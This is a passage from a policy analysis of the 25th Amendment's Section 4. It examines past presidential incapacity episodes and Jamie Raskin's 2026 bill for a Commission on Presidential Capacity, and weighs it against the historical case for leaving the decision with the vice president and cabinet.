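By early 1987 some officials worried that Reagan had lost interest in his work. James Cannon, an aide to the incoming chief of staff, Howard Baker, interviewed White House staff and then suggested that Baker consider Section 4. Baker and his colleagues observed Reagan at meetings the next day, found him attentive and dropped the idea. BuzzFeed News' *How The 25th Amendment Actually Works* takes this account from a 1988 book by the journalists Jane Mayer and Doyle McManus.

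This was the closest the White House had come to the kind of case that most worries reformers, a possible gradual decline in a president who could still walk and talk. The officials relied on their own impressions of him, not on a medical assessment. They may well have been right, since Reagan's doctors told the *New York Times* in 1997 that he had been mentally sound in office. But an aide's impression over lunch is a poor way to detect early dementia, and Reagan's later diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease has kept open the question of whether he was impaired as president.

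Under the Working Group's recommendations, Baker could have asked a senior physician who had a clear duty to answer and specialists to consult. This would have been a real improvement, but it would have helped only if Baker wanted to know the answer or the physician volunteered it to the vice president.

### Mariano's plan for Clinton

The Clinton White House had a binder of contingency plans, but the counsel's office dated it 16 March 1993, about eight weeks after the inauguration. The binder held procedures and draft letters for both Section 3 and Section 4, according to the Clinton Library. The office's files also came to include copies of the Miller Center report and papers from the Working Group.

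In March 1997 Clinton fell in Florida and badly injured the tendon above his knee. Mariano told Bruce Lindsey, a close adviser to the president, that Clinton should invoke Section 3 if he needed a general anaesthetic. Surgeons instead used a spinal anaesthetic, which left him conscious and did not affect his thinking, so she did not recommend a transfer of power. The White House had prepared to invoke the amendment if complications arose.

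This is the best example of the Working Group's approach in practice. The physician had decided in advance what would require a transfer and had told the right person before the operation. We don't know whether Clinton would have followed her advice. It was also an easy case, because the transfer would have lasted a few hours and would not have implied that Clinton was unfit for the job.

Later presidents have handled such cases well. In 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that Vice President Dan Quayle would take over if Bush needed surgery for an irregular heartbeat, though drugs made the operation unnecessary. George W. Bush transferred power for colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007, as Neale (2018) records in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*. The White House Transition Project's *Planning for Presidential Continuity* (2020) describes the norms that have developed around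 anaesthesia, but it identifies errors in the Reagan, Bush and Clinton contingency plans. Someone outside the White House should probably check such plans before an emergency.

These transfers are good evidence that advance planning works when the president cooperates and expects to resume power the same day. They provide almost no evidence about a president who denies being ill. Ruge needed more influence over the White House staff. The problem in 2020 was different, because Trump's doctors concealed the severity of his COVID infection, and a grander title would have done little to make them tell the public the truth.

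### The disputes over Biden's and Trump's physicians

In February 2024, Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor, gave him a physical examination and declared him fit for duty. The examination included detailed neurological checks but no cognitive test. Five months later, after a poor debate performance, Biden ended his re-election campaign. In 2025 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee investigated whether O'Connor and Biden's aides had hidden a mental decline.

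O'Connor appeared under subpoena on 9 July 2025 and declined to answer the committee's questions, citing doctor-patient privilege and his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. In October the committee's Republicans published a report accusing him of helping to conceal Biden's condition and asked the medical board in Washington, DC, to investigate him. Democrats on the committee rejected the accusations, and Biden has said he made the decisions of his presidency himself.

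The inquiry showed that Congress could summon a former White House physician and still learn nothing from him about his patient. It did not establish that Biden had been unable to serve, or that O'Connor had diagnosed an impairment and kept it secret. O'Connor's silence under the Fifth Amendment is not proof of wrongdoing, and lawmakers can't reconstruct a neurological examination from political aides' recollections. A cognitive test in 2024 would have given both sides better evidence, though a normal score would not have ruled out every problem.

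Trump's case illustrates that a good score on a cognitive test may do little to settle doubts about a president's capacity. In April 2025 his physician, Sean Barbabella, reported that Trump had scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for cognitive impairment. The test covers skills such as memory, attention and naming animals, but is not designed to measure whether someone makes sound decisions under pressure. In April 2026 Raskin sent a letter demanding that the White House physician evaluate Trump.

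Raskin's letter demanding an examination is evidence that a senior Democrat doubted Trump's capacity and considered the existing medical reports insufficient. The letter contains no medical findings, so it is not evidence that Trump was impaired. Raskin could not enforce the demand, because no law requires a White House physician to examine a president at a legislator's request or to release the results against the president's wishes.

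## The case for a commission with power to declare a president unable

Raskin had no power in April 2026 to require an examination of the president. H.R. 8275, the bill he introduced a week after his letter, would give Congress that power. It would use the "other body" clause to create a 17-member Commission on Presidential Capacity. If the vice president and a majority of the commission declared the president unable to serve, the vice president would take over at once.

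Rep. Jamie Raskin thinks Congress should have created such a body in 1967, when the 25th Amendment took effect. "We have 535 Members of Congress but just one President," he said in an announcement from his office. When a senator falls ill, 99 others can carry on, but nobody else can do an impaired president's job until someone transfers the powers. Raskin therefore sees a standing commission as part of continuity of government and wants it ready before anyone needs it.

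The practical case rests on the cabinet's weaknesses. In 2020 Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University who wrote a book on Section 4, said that department heads are reluctant to move against their boss and may not be qualified to make a medical judgment. He was thinking of presidents who are impaired but conscious. Calvin Coolidge became deeply depressed after his son died, almost stopped working and slept as many as 15 hours a day. Richard Nixon, by several accounts, was sometimes too drunk to respond to urgent situations. A cabinet might want to spare such a president embarrassment, and Kalt thought a commission might be less reluctant to act.

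Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat with a rival bill, had already pointed out another weakness, which is that the president can fire the cabinet (Associated Press, 2017). A president who heard that eight department heads were about to sign a declaration could dismiss some of them before they signed, but could not dismiss Raskin's commissioners.

The case for a commission does not depend on who is president. In April 2026, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington urged Congress to pass the bill and noted that people had questioned the capacity of Reagan and Biden as well as Trump (CREW, 2026). Raskin focused much more on Trump when he announced the bill, citing his threats to destroy a civilization during the conflict with Iran, his insults to the pope and the images he had posted likening himself to Jesus. A White House spokesman responded by praising Trump's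 "sharpness" and accusing Democrats of covering up Biden's decline, according to Axios' *Dems file long-shot 25th Amendment bill targeting Trump* (2026). Raskin's examples are reasons to examine Trump, though they describe conduct rather than symptoms, and the argument for a permanent commission is stronger without them.

### Who would sit on the commission

Four congressional leaders would choose 16 of the 17 members: the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, each would appoint two physicians, one of them a psychiatrist. The two Democratic leaders would jointly choose four former high officials, and the two Republican leaders another four. These eight must have served as president, vice president, attorney general, surgeon general, or secretary of state, defense or the treasury.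 The 16 members would elect a chair from outside the group, who must be a physician or have held one of those offices.

Raskin announced that each of the four leaders would choose four former officials. That would make 16 officials and, with the doctors, 24 members, not counting the elected chair. The bill provides for only eight former officials, and the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *FAQs* give the same number.

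Raskin's bill bars elected officials at any level, federal employees, and members of the armed forces or reserves from serving on the commission. This excludes the White House physician and everyone else who takes orders from the president, though a doctor at a state university hospital could serve. Under Abrams's plan, two of the president's appointees would have helped choose the doctors. Raskin's bill gives the president no influence over the membership, but it gives party leaders a great deal.

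Once the bill became law, the leaders would have ten days to appoint members, who would then have three more days to elect a chair. The first members would serve until 1 January 2031, but the bill also calls for new appointments by 10 January after each presidential election, starting in 2029. This mismatch is probably a drafting error, since both dates fell in January 2025 in the 2020 version. It could leave two sets of members claiming the same seats for almost two years.

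Members would receive travel expenses but no salary. The bill gives them no staff and no power to subpoena medical records, and it contains no procedure for removing a member who becomes unfit to serve.

### What the members would have to find

The commission would have to find that the president "lacks sufficient understanding or capacity" to carry out the office because of at least one of four things:

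1. a disease or disability of the body;
2. a mental disorder or deficiency;
3. the use of drink or drugs;
4. "any other condition or contingency" that makes the president unable to do the job.

To declare a president unable, the members would have to decide both that the president was impaired and that the impairment amounted to inability, so a diagnosis alone would not be enough. The Working Group wanted different people to make those two judgments, whereas Raskin's commission would make both in a single vote.

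The fourth ground is useful because illness is not the only thing that can stop a president from governing, but it is also the most open to criticism. Joel Goldstein gave the examples of a president who had been kidnapped, was on a missing plane or was out of reliable communication. He told PolitiFact that in such cases "medical expertise would not be called for" (McCarthy, 2020, *House Democrats’ new bill on the 25th Amendment, explained*). But the bill requires the commission to reach its finding through a medical examination, which is impossible if the president is missing.

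The wording is also circular, since it defines inability as anything that makes a president unable. Critics could fear that a commission would stretch it to cover recklessness or bad judgment. The requirement that the president lack understanding or capacity does limit this, but the conduct Raskin listed in his announcement will not reassure critics. Congress could delete the fourth ground with little loss if the cabinet kept its power to act, because department heads can tell when a president is missing.

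### From resolution to report

The commission would examine the president when Congress passed a concurrent resolution ordering it to. Any member could introduce the resolution, and its text could contain only that order. The resolution would follow fast-track rules that Congress wrote in 1990 for votes on closing military bases, with the deadlines cut from weeks to days. Those rules limit debate, so a minority of senators could not block it with a filibuster.

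If the two houses acted one after the other, as the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *25th Amendment Background & Commission Legislation Overview* assumes, and each used all the time allowed, the timetable would be:

1. **Day 0:** a member introduces the resolution.
2. **Day 2:** the Judiciary Committee's 48 hours run out, and the resolution goes to the floor whether or not the committee has approved it.
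3. **Day 3:** the first house votes.
4. **Day 6:** the second house votes, after another 48 hours in committee.
5. **Day 9:** the commission's 72 hours to examine the president run out.
6. **Day 12:** its 72 hours to report run out.

Members could save three days by introducing the resolution in both houses on the same day, bringing the total to nine. The process would take longer if either house was not sitting. A president who lost power on day 12 and contested the finding at once could extend the dispute by up to 27 days, to day 39, and the vice president would be in charge from day 12 onward.

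This timetable suits a slow decline like Coolidge's much better than an emergency. The sponsors' overview gives the example of a night in October 1973 when Nixon was so impaired that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, no longer considered him a "functioning President". (The overview misdates this to 1974.) Kissinger and other senior officials raised the worldwide military alert without him. Even at its fastest, a commission under Raskin's bill would probably have begun work after the crisis was over.

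In an emergency, the vice president would want to go straight to the commission, but the bill does not make clear whether that is allowed. One clause makes the commission the body that carries out Section 4, without conditions, but another has it examine the president only "if directed by Congress". If a president were in a coma, the vice president could telephone the members and collect nine signatures within an hour, and the amendment would require nothing more. The president's aides could still argue that the commission had no authority to act before Congress passed a resolution.

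The broader reading is probably correct, because the narrower one would make part of Section 4 unworkable. If the president contests a finding, the vice president and the commission have four days to repeat it, and two more votes in Congress followed by a new examination could easily take longer. Congress should specify in the bill that the commission can simply send a second letter, as the sponsors assume in their overview.

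The text doesn't limit how often Congress could order an examination. A hostile majority in both houses could order one every month, which is close to what Attorney General Rogers feared in 1958. The president could refuse, but the commission would have to consider the refusal in reaching its conclusion.

### How the votes could fall

Section 4 requires a majority of the "other body", and the bill sets no threshold of its own, so a full commission of 17 would need nine votes. The eight doctors could not reach nine on their own, nor could the eight former officials or either party's eight appointees. If the commission split on party lines, the chair would cast the deciding vote.

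The bill has no tie-breaker if the 16 members split evenly over who should be chair. If anyone fails to make an appointment, the commission consists of the members already appointed, so it would have 16 members and no chair. A finding would still need a majority of nine, which neither party's appointees could reach without at least one vote from the other side. A party that wanted to protect the president could therefore reject every candidate for chair. The deadlock would make a finding less likely but more credible, because it would need some support from both parties' appointees. That support would matter if the president contested the finding and two-thirds of each house had to agree.

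A boycott would have the opposite effect. If the Republican leaders refused to appoint anyone, the same rule would leave eight members, all chosen by Democrats, and five of them would be a majority. It is doubtful whether they could elect a chair, because the bill calls for a majority vote "of the 16 members" but sets the quorum at half plus one of those appointed. Adding a chair would not change the threshold, since five is also a majority of nine.

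Without the rule, either party could prevent the commission from ever operating. But the rule goes too far, because five people chosen by one party could make the finding, and a transfer of power would then need only the vice president's agreement. Congress could instead require a minimum number of members from each party's side. It could also let a professional body fill any empty medical seats, much as Abrams wanted the Institute of Medicine to shortlist his panel.

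### The earlier bills

Raskin introduced the first version of his bill, the *Oversight Commission on Presidential Capacity Act* (2017), in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2017. Blumenauer's bill, H.R. 2093, followed eight days later. Raskin tried again in October 2020, a week after Trump announced that he had COVID.

| Bill | Members | Physicians required | Former officials required | Majority |
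|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1987 (Raskin, 2017) | 11, including a chair | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| H.R. 2093 (Blumenauer, 2017) | All living former presidents and vice presidents | None | All | Varies |
| H.R. 8548 (Raskin, 2020) | 17, including a chair | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| H.R. 8275 (Raskin, 2026) | 17, including a chair | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The biggest change came between 2017 and 2020. In the first version, doctors held eight of the 11 seats and could have made a finding on their own. The Congressional Research Service called this a "medical professionals" model. By adding six former top officials, Raskin ended the doctors' majority and gave equal weight to people who knew what the job demanded. This was an improvement, because judging whether a president can still do the job takes more than medical knowledge.

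The 2020 bill also added the fourth ground, the rule on missed appointments and a role for the vice president in the commission's report. Under the 2017 bill, the commission would only have described its findings to Congress, but under the later versions it must include the formal declaration that Section 4 requires. The text of the 2026 bill is almost identical to that of the 2020 bill, apart from the dates.

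Blumenauer would instead have given the job to every living former president and vice president, for life. According to the summary in Legilist's *Strengthening and Clarifying the 25th Amendment Act of 2017* (2017), the bill excluded anyone whom Congress had impeached and convicted, and anyone currently serving as president or vice president. Members could remove one of their own by majority vote, and the body would lapse if fewer than two eligible people were alive. The Hill's *House Democrat introduces bill to amend presidential removal procedures* quotes a statement in which Blumenauer said, "It is hard to imagine a better group."

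His plan has several advantages. Nobody would appoint the members, so no party leader could pick them with a particular president in mind. They would know the demands of the office better than anyone, and nothing in the bill would stop them from consulting doctors. They could also consider a president's condition without waiting for a resolution from Congress.

But the membership would depend on who had won past elections and who was still alive. When Blumenauer introduced the bill, six Democrats and four Republicans qualified, so the Democrats would have had a majority. Two of these ten people, Jimmy Carter and George H. W. Bush, were 92, and another, Bill Clinton, was married to the candidate Trump had just defeated. Raskin's equal division between the parties better protects against one party getting a majority by chance. Blumenauer's bill had only five cosponsors when the Congressional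 Research Service reviewed it, compared with 67 for Raskin's.

### What the commission could do without the vice president

Even a unanimous vote of the 17-member commission would not transfer power without the vice president's agreement. Raskin told reporters in 2020 that the commission "can act only in concert with the vice president". Under his bill, the commission would prepare its report "in consultation with" the vice president and send it to the Speaker and the president pro tempore. A vice president who disagreed would have to attach a statement explaining why. Congress would still receive the commission's declaration in the report, but the declaration would have no legal effect.

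A reluctant vice president would thus turn Raskin's commission into something like Abrams's medical panel. Kalt thought the commission's report could still push the president's capacity to the top of the political agenda, and a vice president might find it hard to explain in writing why nine or more people who had studied the question were wrong. The bill sets aside federal medical privacy rules so that the commission can send its findings to Congress. It neither requires nor forbids publication, but a report that had reached the leaders of both houses would be unlikely to stay secret. Gilbert's warning that published findings weaken a president would then apply to one who was still in office.

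The commission's vote, as distinct from its report, would change the outcome only when the vice president wanted to act and the cabinet refused. In the best-known cases, however, the vice president held back. In 1881 Garfield's cabinet was willing, but Chester Arthur, anxious not to look like a usurper, went home to New York and stayed in near seclusion until Garfield died. A century later, Vice President Bush deferred to Reagan's aides. A commentator quoted by the Congressional Research Service concluded that "vice-presidential timidity was a greater problem than vice-presidential aggression."

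An independent finding might well embolden a timid vice president, but an advisory panel could provide that finding too. The case for giving the commission a vote therefore depends on how often a cabinet would refuse a vice president who was ready to act. There is very little evidence on this because nobody has ever invoked Section 4. Blumenauer's point about dismissal is the best reason to expect such refusals, because a president who suspected the vice president could replace wavering department heads but not the members of a commission.

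Raskin seems to recognise how much depends on the vice president. In April 2026 he discussed their options with House Democrats on a private call. NOTUS's *Democrats Weigh a Fight Over Impeachment or the 25th Amendment* reported that, according to at least one person on the call, he suggested impeachment was the better path because it would not require JD Vance's approval. Vance was unlikely to cooperate, so the bill never offered Trump's critics a quick way to remove Trump.

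### Would the commission replace the cabinet?

Raskin's office and legal scholars disagree about whether the cabinet would keep its power. According to Raskin's announcement, the vice president could act with most of the cabinet or most of the commission, and the sponsors' FAQs also describe two routes. Kalt, however, wrote that the commission would take over the cabinet's role, and Goldstein told PolitiFact that it would act with the vice president "instead of the Cabinet". The Congressional Research Service also wrote that such a panel "would displace the Cabinet's default role".

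The amendment's wording can support both readings. It requires the vice president and a majority of "either" the department heads "or" the other body. This could mean that both groups remain available and the vice president can pick one, or that the cabinet has the role until Congress gives it to someone else. Senator Javits said in 1965 that Congress could make the new body's authority exclusive. That fits the first reading a little better, since he would have had little need to say so if exclusivity were automatic. Most expert commentary favours the second. The bill does not settle the question, because it calls the commission "the body" that carries out Section 4 and does not mention the cabinet.

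A law creating the commission, though meant to make Section 4 more reliable, could make it harder to use in even the simplest emergency. Suppose Congress has created the commission and a president is shot. The vice president and eight department heads sign a declaration within the hour, as they could today. When the president recovers enough to object, his lawyers argue that the cabinet lost its power when the commission was created, so the declaration was void and every order the acting president gave was unlawful. If the vice president had instead waited for the commission, and the commission had waited for Congress, the country could have gone for days without anyone clearly in charge.

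A sentence preserving the cabinet's role would help, and Raskin evidently intends that result. Some doubt would remain, because Congress can't add a second route if the amendment permits only one at a time. The sentence would still be much better than silence, because courts and legislators would know what Congress meant and a vice president would have a statute to rely on. A vice president could then choose whichever group was more likely to agree, but that is a smaller danger than a disputed transfer of power, because a president can contest any finding and Congress would decide.

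### Congress's role in choosing and directing the members

Kalt expected the bill to face constitutional challenges because Congress would both select the commission and direct its work. The objection to selection has a strong precedent in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Supreme Court held that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission who enforced the law, because the Constitution gives the power to appoint federal officers to the president, the courts and department heads. Helping to transfer the president's powers is arguably more important than enforcing campaign finance rules.

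The sponsors answer persuasively that the 25th Amendment is a specific grant of power. It lets Congress provide the body "by law" and puts no limits on its membership. In the 1965 debates, members of Congress suggested that Congress could even name itself as the body. If it can, it is hard to see why its leaders may not choose the body's members.

The concurrent resolution is harder to defend. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that when Congress acts to change the legal position of people outside the legislative branch, it must pass the measure through both houses and present it to the president. Raskin's resolution would deliberately skip the president because no president would sign an order for his own examination. The sponsors could reply that the resolution only directs a legislative body to start work, and that the president can refuse to be examined. But a refusal would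 count against him, so the resolution would still affect his position.

Another objection is fairness. Congressional leaders would choose the commission, and both houses would order the examination and judge the result if the president contested it. The two-thirds requirement protects the president at the last stage, but a simple majority could start the process. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the vice president, instead of Congress, request an examination. That would remove the legal difficulty with the resolution and make harassment less likely, but it would also let a loyal vice president prevent any examination. Raskin's version at least ensures that someone outside the executive branch can demand one.

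Courts might never resolve these disputes, since judges could treat them, like the meaning of inability, as political questions. An acting president could then govern for weeks while the president's supporters called the commission illegal and no court ruled on the claim. This is another reason for Congress to repair the bill's text now, so that its legal basis is as uncontroversial as possible before anyone uses it.

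### The bill after the November 2026 elections

H.R. 8275, the 2026 bill, has gone no further than its predecessors. The House referred the 2017 bill to a subcommittee, where it stayed, according to ProPublica's *Oversight Commission on Presidential Capacity Act* (2017). The 2020 bill died after referral to the Judiciary and Rules committees. The 2026 bill went to the same two committees and was still there in August. It had 84 cosponsors by 6 May 2026, more than either earlier version, but all were Democrats. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Raskin would have to introduce it again.

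Raskin's prospects in the next Congress are better. Democrats won both houses in November, and he is in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, one of the two committees that consider the bill. He could hold hearings and bring it to a committee vote, which no version has had. But his public remarks since the campaign ended have been about impeachment. "We're not afraid to impeach Donald Trump," he said on Election Day (Barker, 2026, *As Democrats take the House, Raskin contemplates a third Trump impeachment*). His party's leaders are less eager, and a week later they told reporters that their first priority was affordability (Barker, 2026, *Poised to head the House Judiciary Committee, Raskin considers impeaching Trump*).

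Passing the bill would also be harder than passing a resolution under it. The fast-track rules would apply only once the commission existed, so senators could filibuster the bill, and Trump could veto it. Delaying the commission's start until January 2029, when the next presidential term begins, might avoid a veto. Trump would then give up nothing by signing, and members of both parties would have to vote without knowing which party's president the commission would examine first. Raskin would have to accept that the commission could not examine Trump in his current term.

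## The case for leaving the decision with the vice president and cabinet

Proposals for commissions like Raskin's are older than the 25th Amendment. Between 1955 and 1965, a former president, a former vice president, several members of Congress and several professors suggested more than a dozen such commissions. The amendment's drafters gave the decision to the vice president and cabinet instead, and the case for keeping it there still rests largely on arguments from those years.

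### The commissions proposed before 1967

Dwight Eisenhower's heart attack in September 1955 started the debate. His doctors informally estimated how long he would be ill, officials listed the decisions that could not wait, and Attorney General Herbert Brownell advised the cabinet that Vice President Richard Nixon did not need to take over, which everyone accepted. The timing was lucky, because Congress was away and there was no crisis abroad. According to BuzzFeed News, Nixon and Eisenhower's senior adviser, Sherman Adams, later admitted that these arrangements might have failed in an emergency. Eisenhower was not certain he could have exercised his judgment in the first 48 hours.

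Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, sent out a questionnaire on how to handle a president's inability. The replies were "conflicting and confusing", according to *Presidential Succession and Disability*. Some people wanted Congress to decide, and others preferred the Supreme Court, the National Security Council or a special commission. Feerick (1963), in *The Problem of Presidential Inability*, collected the main proposals a month before Kennedy's death. Five of them give an idea of the range:

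| Proposer | Who would decide | Part played by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Truman, former president | The vice president, the chief justice, the Speaker and the four party leaders in Congress, subject to a two-thirds vote of Congress | A group from leading medical schools, chosen by the commission |
| Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* | Cabinet members and congressional leaders of both parties | Five hospital doctors, chosen by the surgeon general |
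| Representative Kenneth Keating (1957) | Two Supreme Court justices, four congressional leaders and three cabinet members, with the vice president as a non-voting chair | Medical advice to the commission |
| Arnold Lien, a professor at Washington University | Five or seven people appointed by the Supreme Court | Specialists employed by the commission |
| Senator J. William Fulbright and Representative Peter Frelinghuysen | The Supreme Court, once two-thirds of each house had raised the question | Medical testimony to the Court |

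Truman's plan was the harshest, because the vice president would have become president for the rest of the term even if the president recovered completely. Krock would have let any two members from outside the president's party call a meeting. Under Keating's bill, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Presidential Inability* (1957), three members could start an inquiry and six could declare the president unable to serve. The president could not return until the commission agreed he had recovered. In all five plans the vice president either had no vote or could be outvoted, whereas under Section 4 nobody can transfer power without the vice president.

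James MacGregor Burns, whose 1964 testimony Abrams quotes, wanted a commission that would appoint a separate panel of physicians. The doctors would report the facts, and "experienced, reasonably disinterested men" would make the judgment. He did not trust the cabinet to choose the doctors because it was so political.

On 20 January 1958 Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote to Keating that all the Supreme Court justices thought it inadvisable for any of them to serve on such a commission. He cited the separation of powers and the nature of judicial work. He added that a dispute over a president's inability might come before the Court, and if the justices who had served on the commission had to withdraw, too few might remain to hear it. Warren called these objections "insurmountable", and Keating left the justices out of his 1961 version.

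Including Supreme Court justices might not have kept politics out of such a body. Feerick recalled the commission that Congress created to settle the disputed presidential election of 1876. Five of its fifteen members were justices, and it still divided eight to seven along party lines.

### How the cabinet got the job

Eisenhower considered a commission and turned it down. Brownell (1958) recounts in *Presidential Disability* that one of the plans first submitted to the president included a commission. The version Eisenhower approved in 1957 let the vice president take over with the written approval of most of the cabinet. The president could return simply by declaring himself well, and Congress could impeach him if he was wrong.

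In February 1958 William Rogers, Brownell's successor as attorney general, revised the plan to let the vice president and cabinet dispute a president's recovery before Congress. Neither house debated any proposal on the floor in this period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 4*. Meanwhile the American Bar Association and two New York bar groups backed a much shorter amendment that would have left Congress to choose the method by law.

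The draft in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Presidential Inability and Vacancies in the Office of the Vice President* (1964) named the department heads and added the "other body" clause. At a 1965 hearing, Birch Bayh explained that the cabinet seemed the best choice, but "if history proves we are wrong", Congress could pick another body by statute, without a second constitutional amendment.

The drafters planned for a possible commission, as Bayh explained, so Congress would not betray the amendment's design by creating one. Defenders of the cabinet have to show instead that it is still the better choice.

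### Whether anyone needs a fact-finding body

Brownell thought history had shown commissions to be unnecessary. He wrote that nobody had ever had real difficulty telling whether a president was disabled. Garfield's cabinet had agreed unanimously that Chester Arthur should take over. Arthur and, later, Thomas Marshall held back because taking over might have permanently removed a living president from office. Brownell argued that vice presidents would act without a commission if the Constitution made clear that the transfer of power was temporary.

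This fits Garfield much better than Wilson. Brownell himself wrote that Wilson's wife, doctor and staff had carefully hidden his condition from the public. Rogers (1958) went further in *Presidential Inability*, a speech to Yale law graduates, and said that the vice president and cabinet had also been "kept in the dark". The vice president and cabinet needed someone to find out the facts. The amendment has since made transfers of power temporary, as Brownell wanted, but Vice President Bush still did not take over when Reagan was in surgery in 1981.

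Brownell also argued that a commission would be either unnecessary or harmful. No inquiry is needed if a president is unconscious or admits that he is unable to serve. Brownell accepted that there would be a real dispute if a president was unable to serve but denied it, but he thought outsiders should not settle it, because their decision would look political and they might divide almost evenly. He asked what authority a president would have after a commission of seven had found him fit by four votes to three.

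Abrams's reply, that a cabinet can also split by one vote, only partly answers this. A cabinet that decides against acting does not have to publish a count, or even hold a vote. Raskin's commission would have to report to Congress whatever it decided, so a president who survived by nine votes to eight would probably have to govern with everyone knowing it. But if nine of the fifteen cabinet members privately thought the president was unable to serve and the vice president ignored them, the public would have good reason to want to know.

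Brownell also worried about delay. He told Celler's subcommittee that a commission's investigations, hearings and votes could take days or even weeks, while newspapers reported doctors contradicting each other. Raskin's timetable of nine to twelve days would be too long in an emergency, though not in a gradual decline.

### A hostile commission

Brownell, not Rogers, warned of a "hostile commission" in his testimony of 1 April 1957. He said that formal procedures for examining a president would put the president constantly on trial over his health and allow such a commission to harass him "at all times". He added that compulsory examinations would affront the president's dignity and degrade the office.

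Rogers made a related argument in his speech a year later. He said that nobody could use the decision to harass the president as long as it stayed within the executive branch, but that giving it to a medical commission, or sharing it with anyone else outside the executive, would allow political and personal attacks. He asked his audience to imagine the procedure in the hands of the Congress that fought Andrew Johnson after the Civil War. The House impeached Johnson in 1868 by 126 votes to 47, and the Senate came within one vote of removing him. Rogers thought such a Congress would have used any power over presidential inability against the president, weakening the presidency just when he most needed its full authority.

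This argument was stronger in 1958 than it is now. Keating's commission could have removed a president's powers without giving the vice president a vote. A commission under Section 4 would need the vice president's agreement.

However, repeated examinations can damage a president politically even if he keeps his powers, and Raskin's bill sets no limit on them. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting itself to ordering one examination a year unless the vice president asked for another. The objection is a good reason to change the bill, but not enough to reject every commission.

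Rogers was also too confident about the executive branch. At the 1957 hearing, Keating feared that the vice president and cabinet might "gang up on" a healthy president. They could declare him unable to serve, he could declare himself able the next day, and they could repeat their declaration the day after. Brownell thought this almost impossible, because a vice president who tried it without public support would destroy himself politically. The drafters still gave Congress the last word, partly to deter such abuse, as the Congressional Research Service observed in 1999.

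### Deciders who answer to voters

Many opponents of commissions wanted the decision to stay with people the voters had chosen. Brownell wrote that officers of medical and legal societies had "no public responsibility" and should serve only as advisers, if at all. He also objected to congressional leaders, because each represents one state or district and only the president and vice president have been elected by the whole country. Hoover wanted department and agency heads to decide, because they belonged to the party that had won the election.

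Feerick agreed in 1963 that it would be undemocratic to give such power to a commission whose members might never have stood for election. He thought a medical commission would be "absurd" because inability is much more than a medical question. Bayh also had doubts about relying on doctors, and said years later that the president's physician should not make those judgments himself.

The objection to doctors is weak against current proposals, since Abrams's panel would have no vote and physicians would be a minority on Raskin's body. It was a fairer criticism of Raskin's 2017 bill, which gave physicians a majority.

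The argument about elections is more serious, but it supports the vice president much better than the cabinet. Feerick pointed out that nobody elects the cabinet and feared that it might end up governing in the president's place. He wanted the vice president to decide alone, with a constitutional recommendation to consult the department heads. Eisenhower and Nixon had agreed on a similar arrangement in March 1958, and Kennedy and Johnson adopted it in 1961.

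Section 4 already requires the elected vice president's approval, so replacing department heads with commissioners would only swap one group of unelected people for another. The department heads have a stronger democratic claim, however, because an elected president nominated them and the Senate confirmed them. Raskin's commissioners would owe their positions to four party leaders, and most voters cannot vote for or against any of the four. The cabinet's advantage is modest and comes from the same appointments that make its members reluctant to act.

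### Loyalty as a safeguard

Celler pressed Brownell on this problem in 1957, asking whether cabinet members owed the president personal loyalty. Brownell answered that their highest loyalty was to the Constitution, and that friendship with the president was an advantage. If the vice president took over, he said, Americans would first want to know whether the president's own friends thought it was right. Without their support, he argued, the country would be divided at the worst possible time.

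Celler then raised the concern that cabinet members would fear for their jobs, since a president who recovered might dismiss everyone who had declared him unable to serve. Brownell said the historical record gave no grounds for this fear, but Representative William McCulloch of Ohio reminded him of Robert Lansing, the secretary of state whom Wilson forced out. Brownell replied that Lansing had lost his job because nobody knew whether Wilson could take back his powers after a transfer, a doubt that Brownell's amendment would remove. This is not very convincing, because a president who was sure to return would also regain the power to dismiss people.

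Kalt gives the best modern version of Brownell's argument. He writes that the drafters of Section 4 chose the cabinet partly because they knew it would tend to be loyal. They wanted power to pass quickly if a president was in a coma, which even a loyal cabinet would recognise. They also wanted to protect the position of a president who was well enough to insist that he was able, and a loyal cabinet makes it harder to move against him. The Congressional Research Service similarly reports that the amendment's supporters denied that Section 4 was a way to remove an unpopular or failed president.

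An elected president needs protection from rivals who could describe stubbornness, bad temper or an unpopular war as signs of illness, and the president's own appointees are unlikely to go along with them. Their loyalty also makes any declaration they sign more believable. If eight people who owe their careers to a president say that he cannot do the job, most of the public will probably conclude that something is badly wrong.

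But the same loyalty protects a president who is conscious, impaired and sure that he is well. The cabinet might stay silent because he is able to serve, or because its members are fond of him, afraid of him or worried about their careers, and the public cannot tell which. Section 4 might have covered both the severely depressed Coolidge and the drunken Nixon, but either could have told his cabinet that nothing was wrong.

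The vice president and Congress already protect such a president under Section 4, and Congress must decide publicly, after the president has had a chance to answer. The cabinet can protect him much earlier and in private by never raising the question, which leaves Congress with nothing to decide. Kalt is persuasive about what the drafters intended, but he does not show that a president who would win in Congress also needs a loyal cabinet to stop the case from getting there.

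Abrams notes that Feerick, in his later writings, conceded that the amendment "did not work as it was intended in 1981 and 1985", when Reagan was in hospital. Feerick blamed political considerations and saw no basic weakness in the amendment. Abrams replied that political considerations will be present whenever anyone suspects that a president is disabled. Abrams has the stronger argument, because a procedure for judging presidents has to work among people with political interests. But this does not show that commissioners would behave any better, and Brownell had a fair answer to reformers when he wrote that no procedure can succeed if most of the people involved are "rogues".

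### Why impeachment does not fit illness

Some opponents of a commission believed Congress already had the power it needed. Feerick argued in 1963 that impeachment was the proper remedy for a president who had become insane and would not step aside. He could cite the Constitutional Convention, where Madison wanted some defence against a president's "incapacity, negligence or perfidy". He also thought Congress could act as quickly as any commission, as it had when it declared war after Pearl Harbor.

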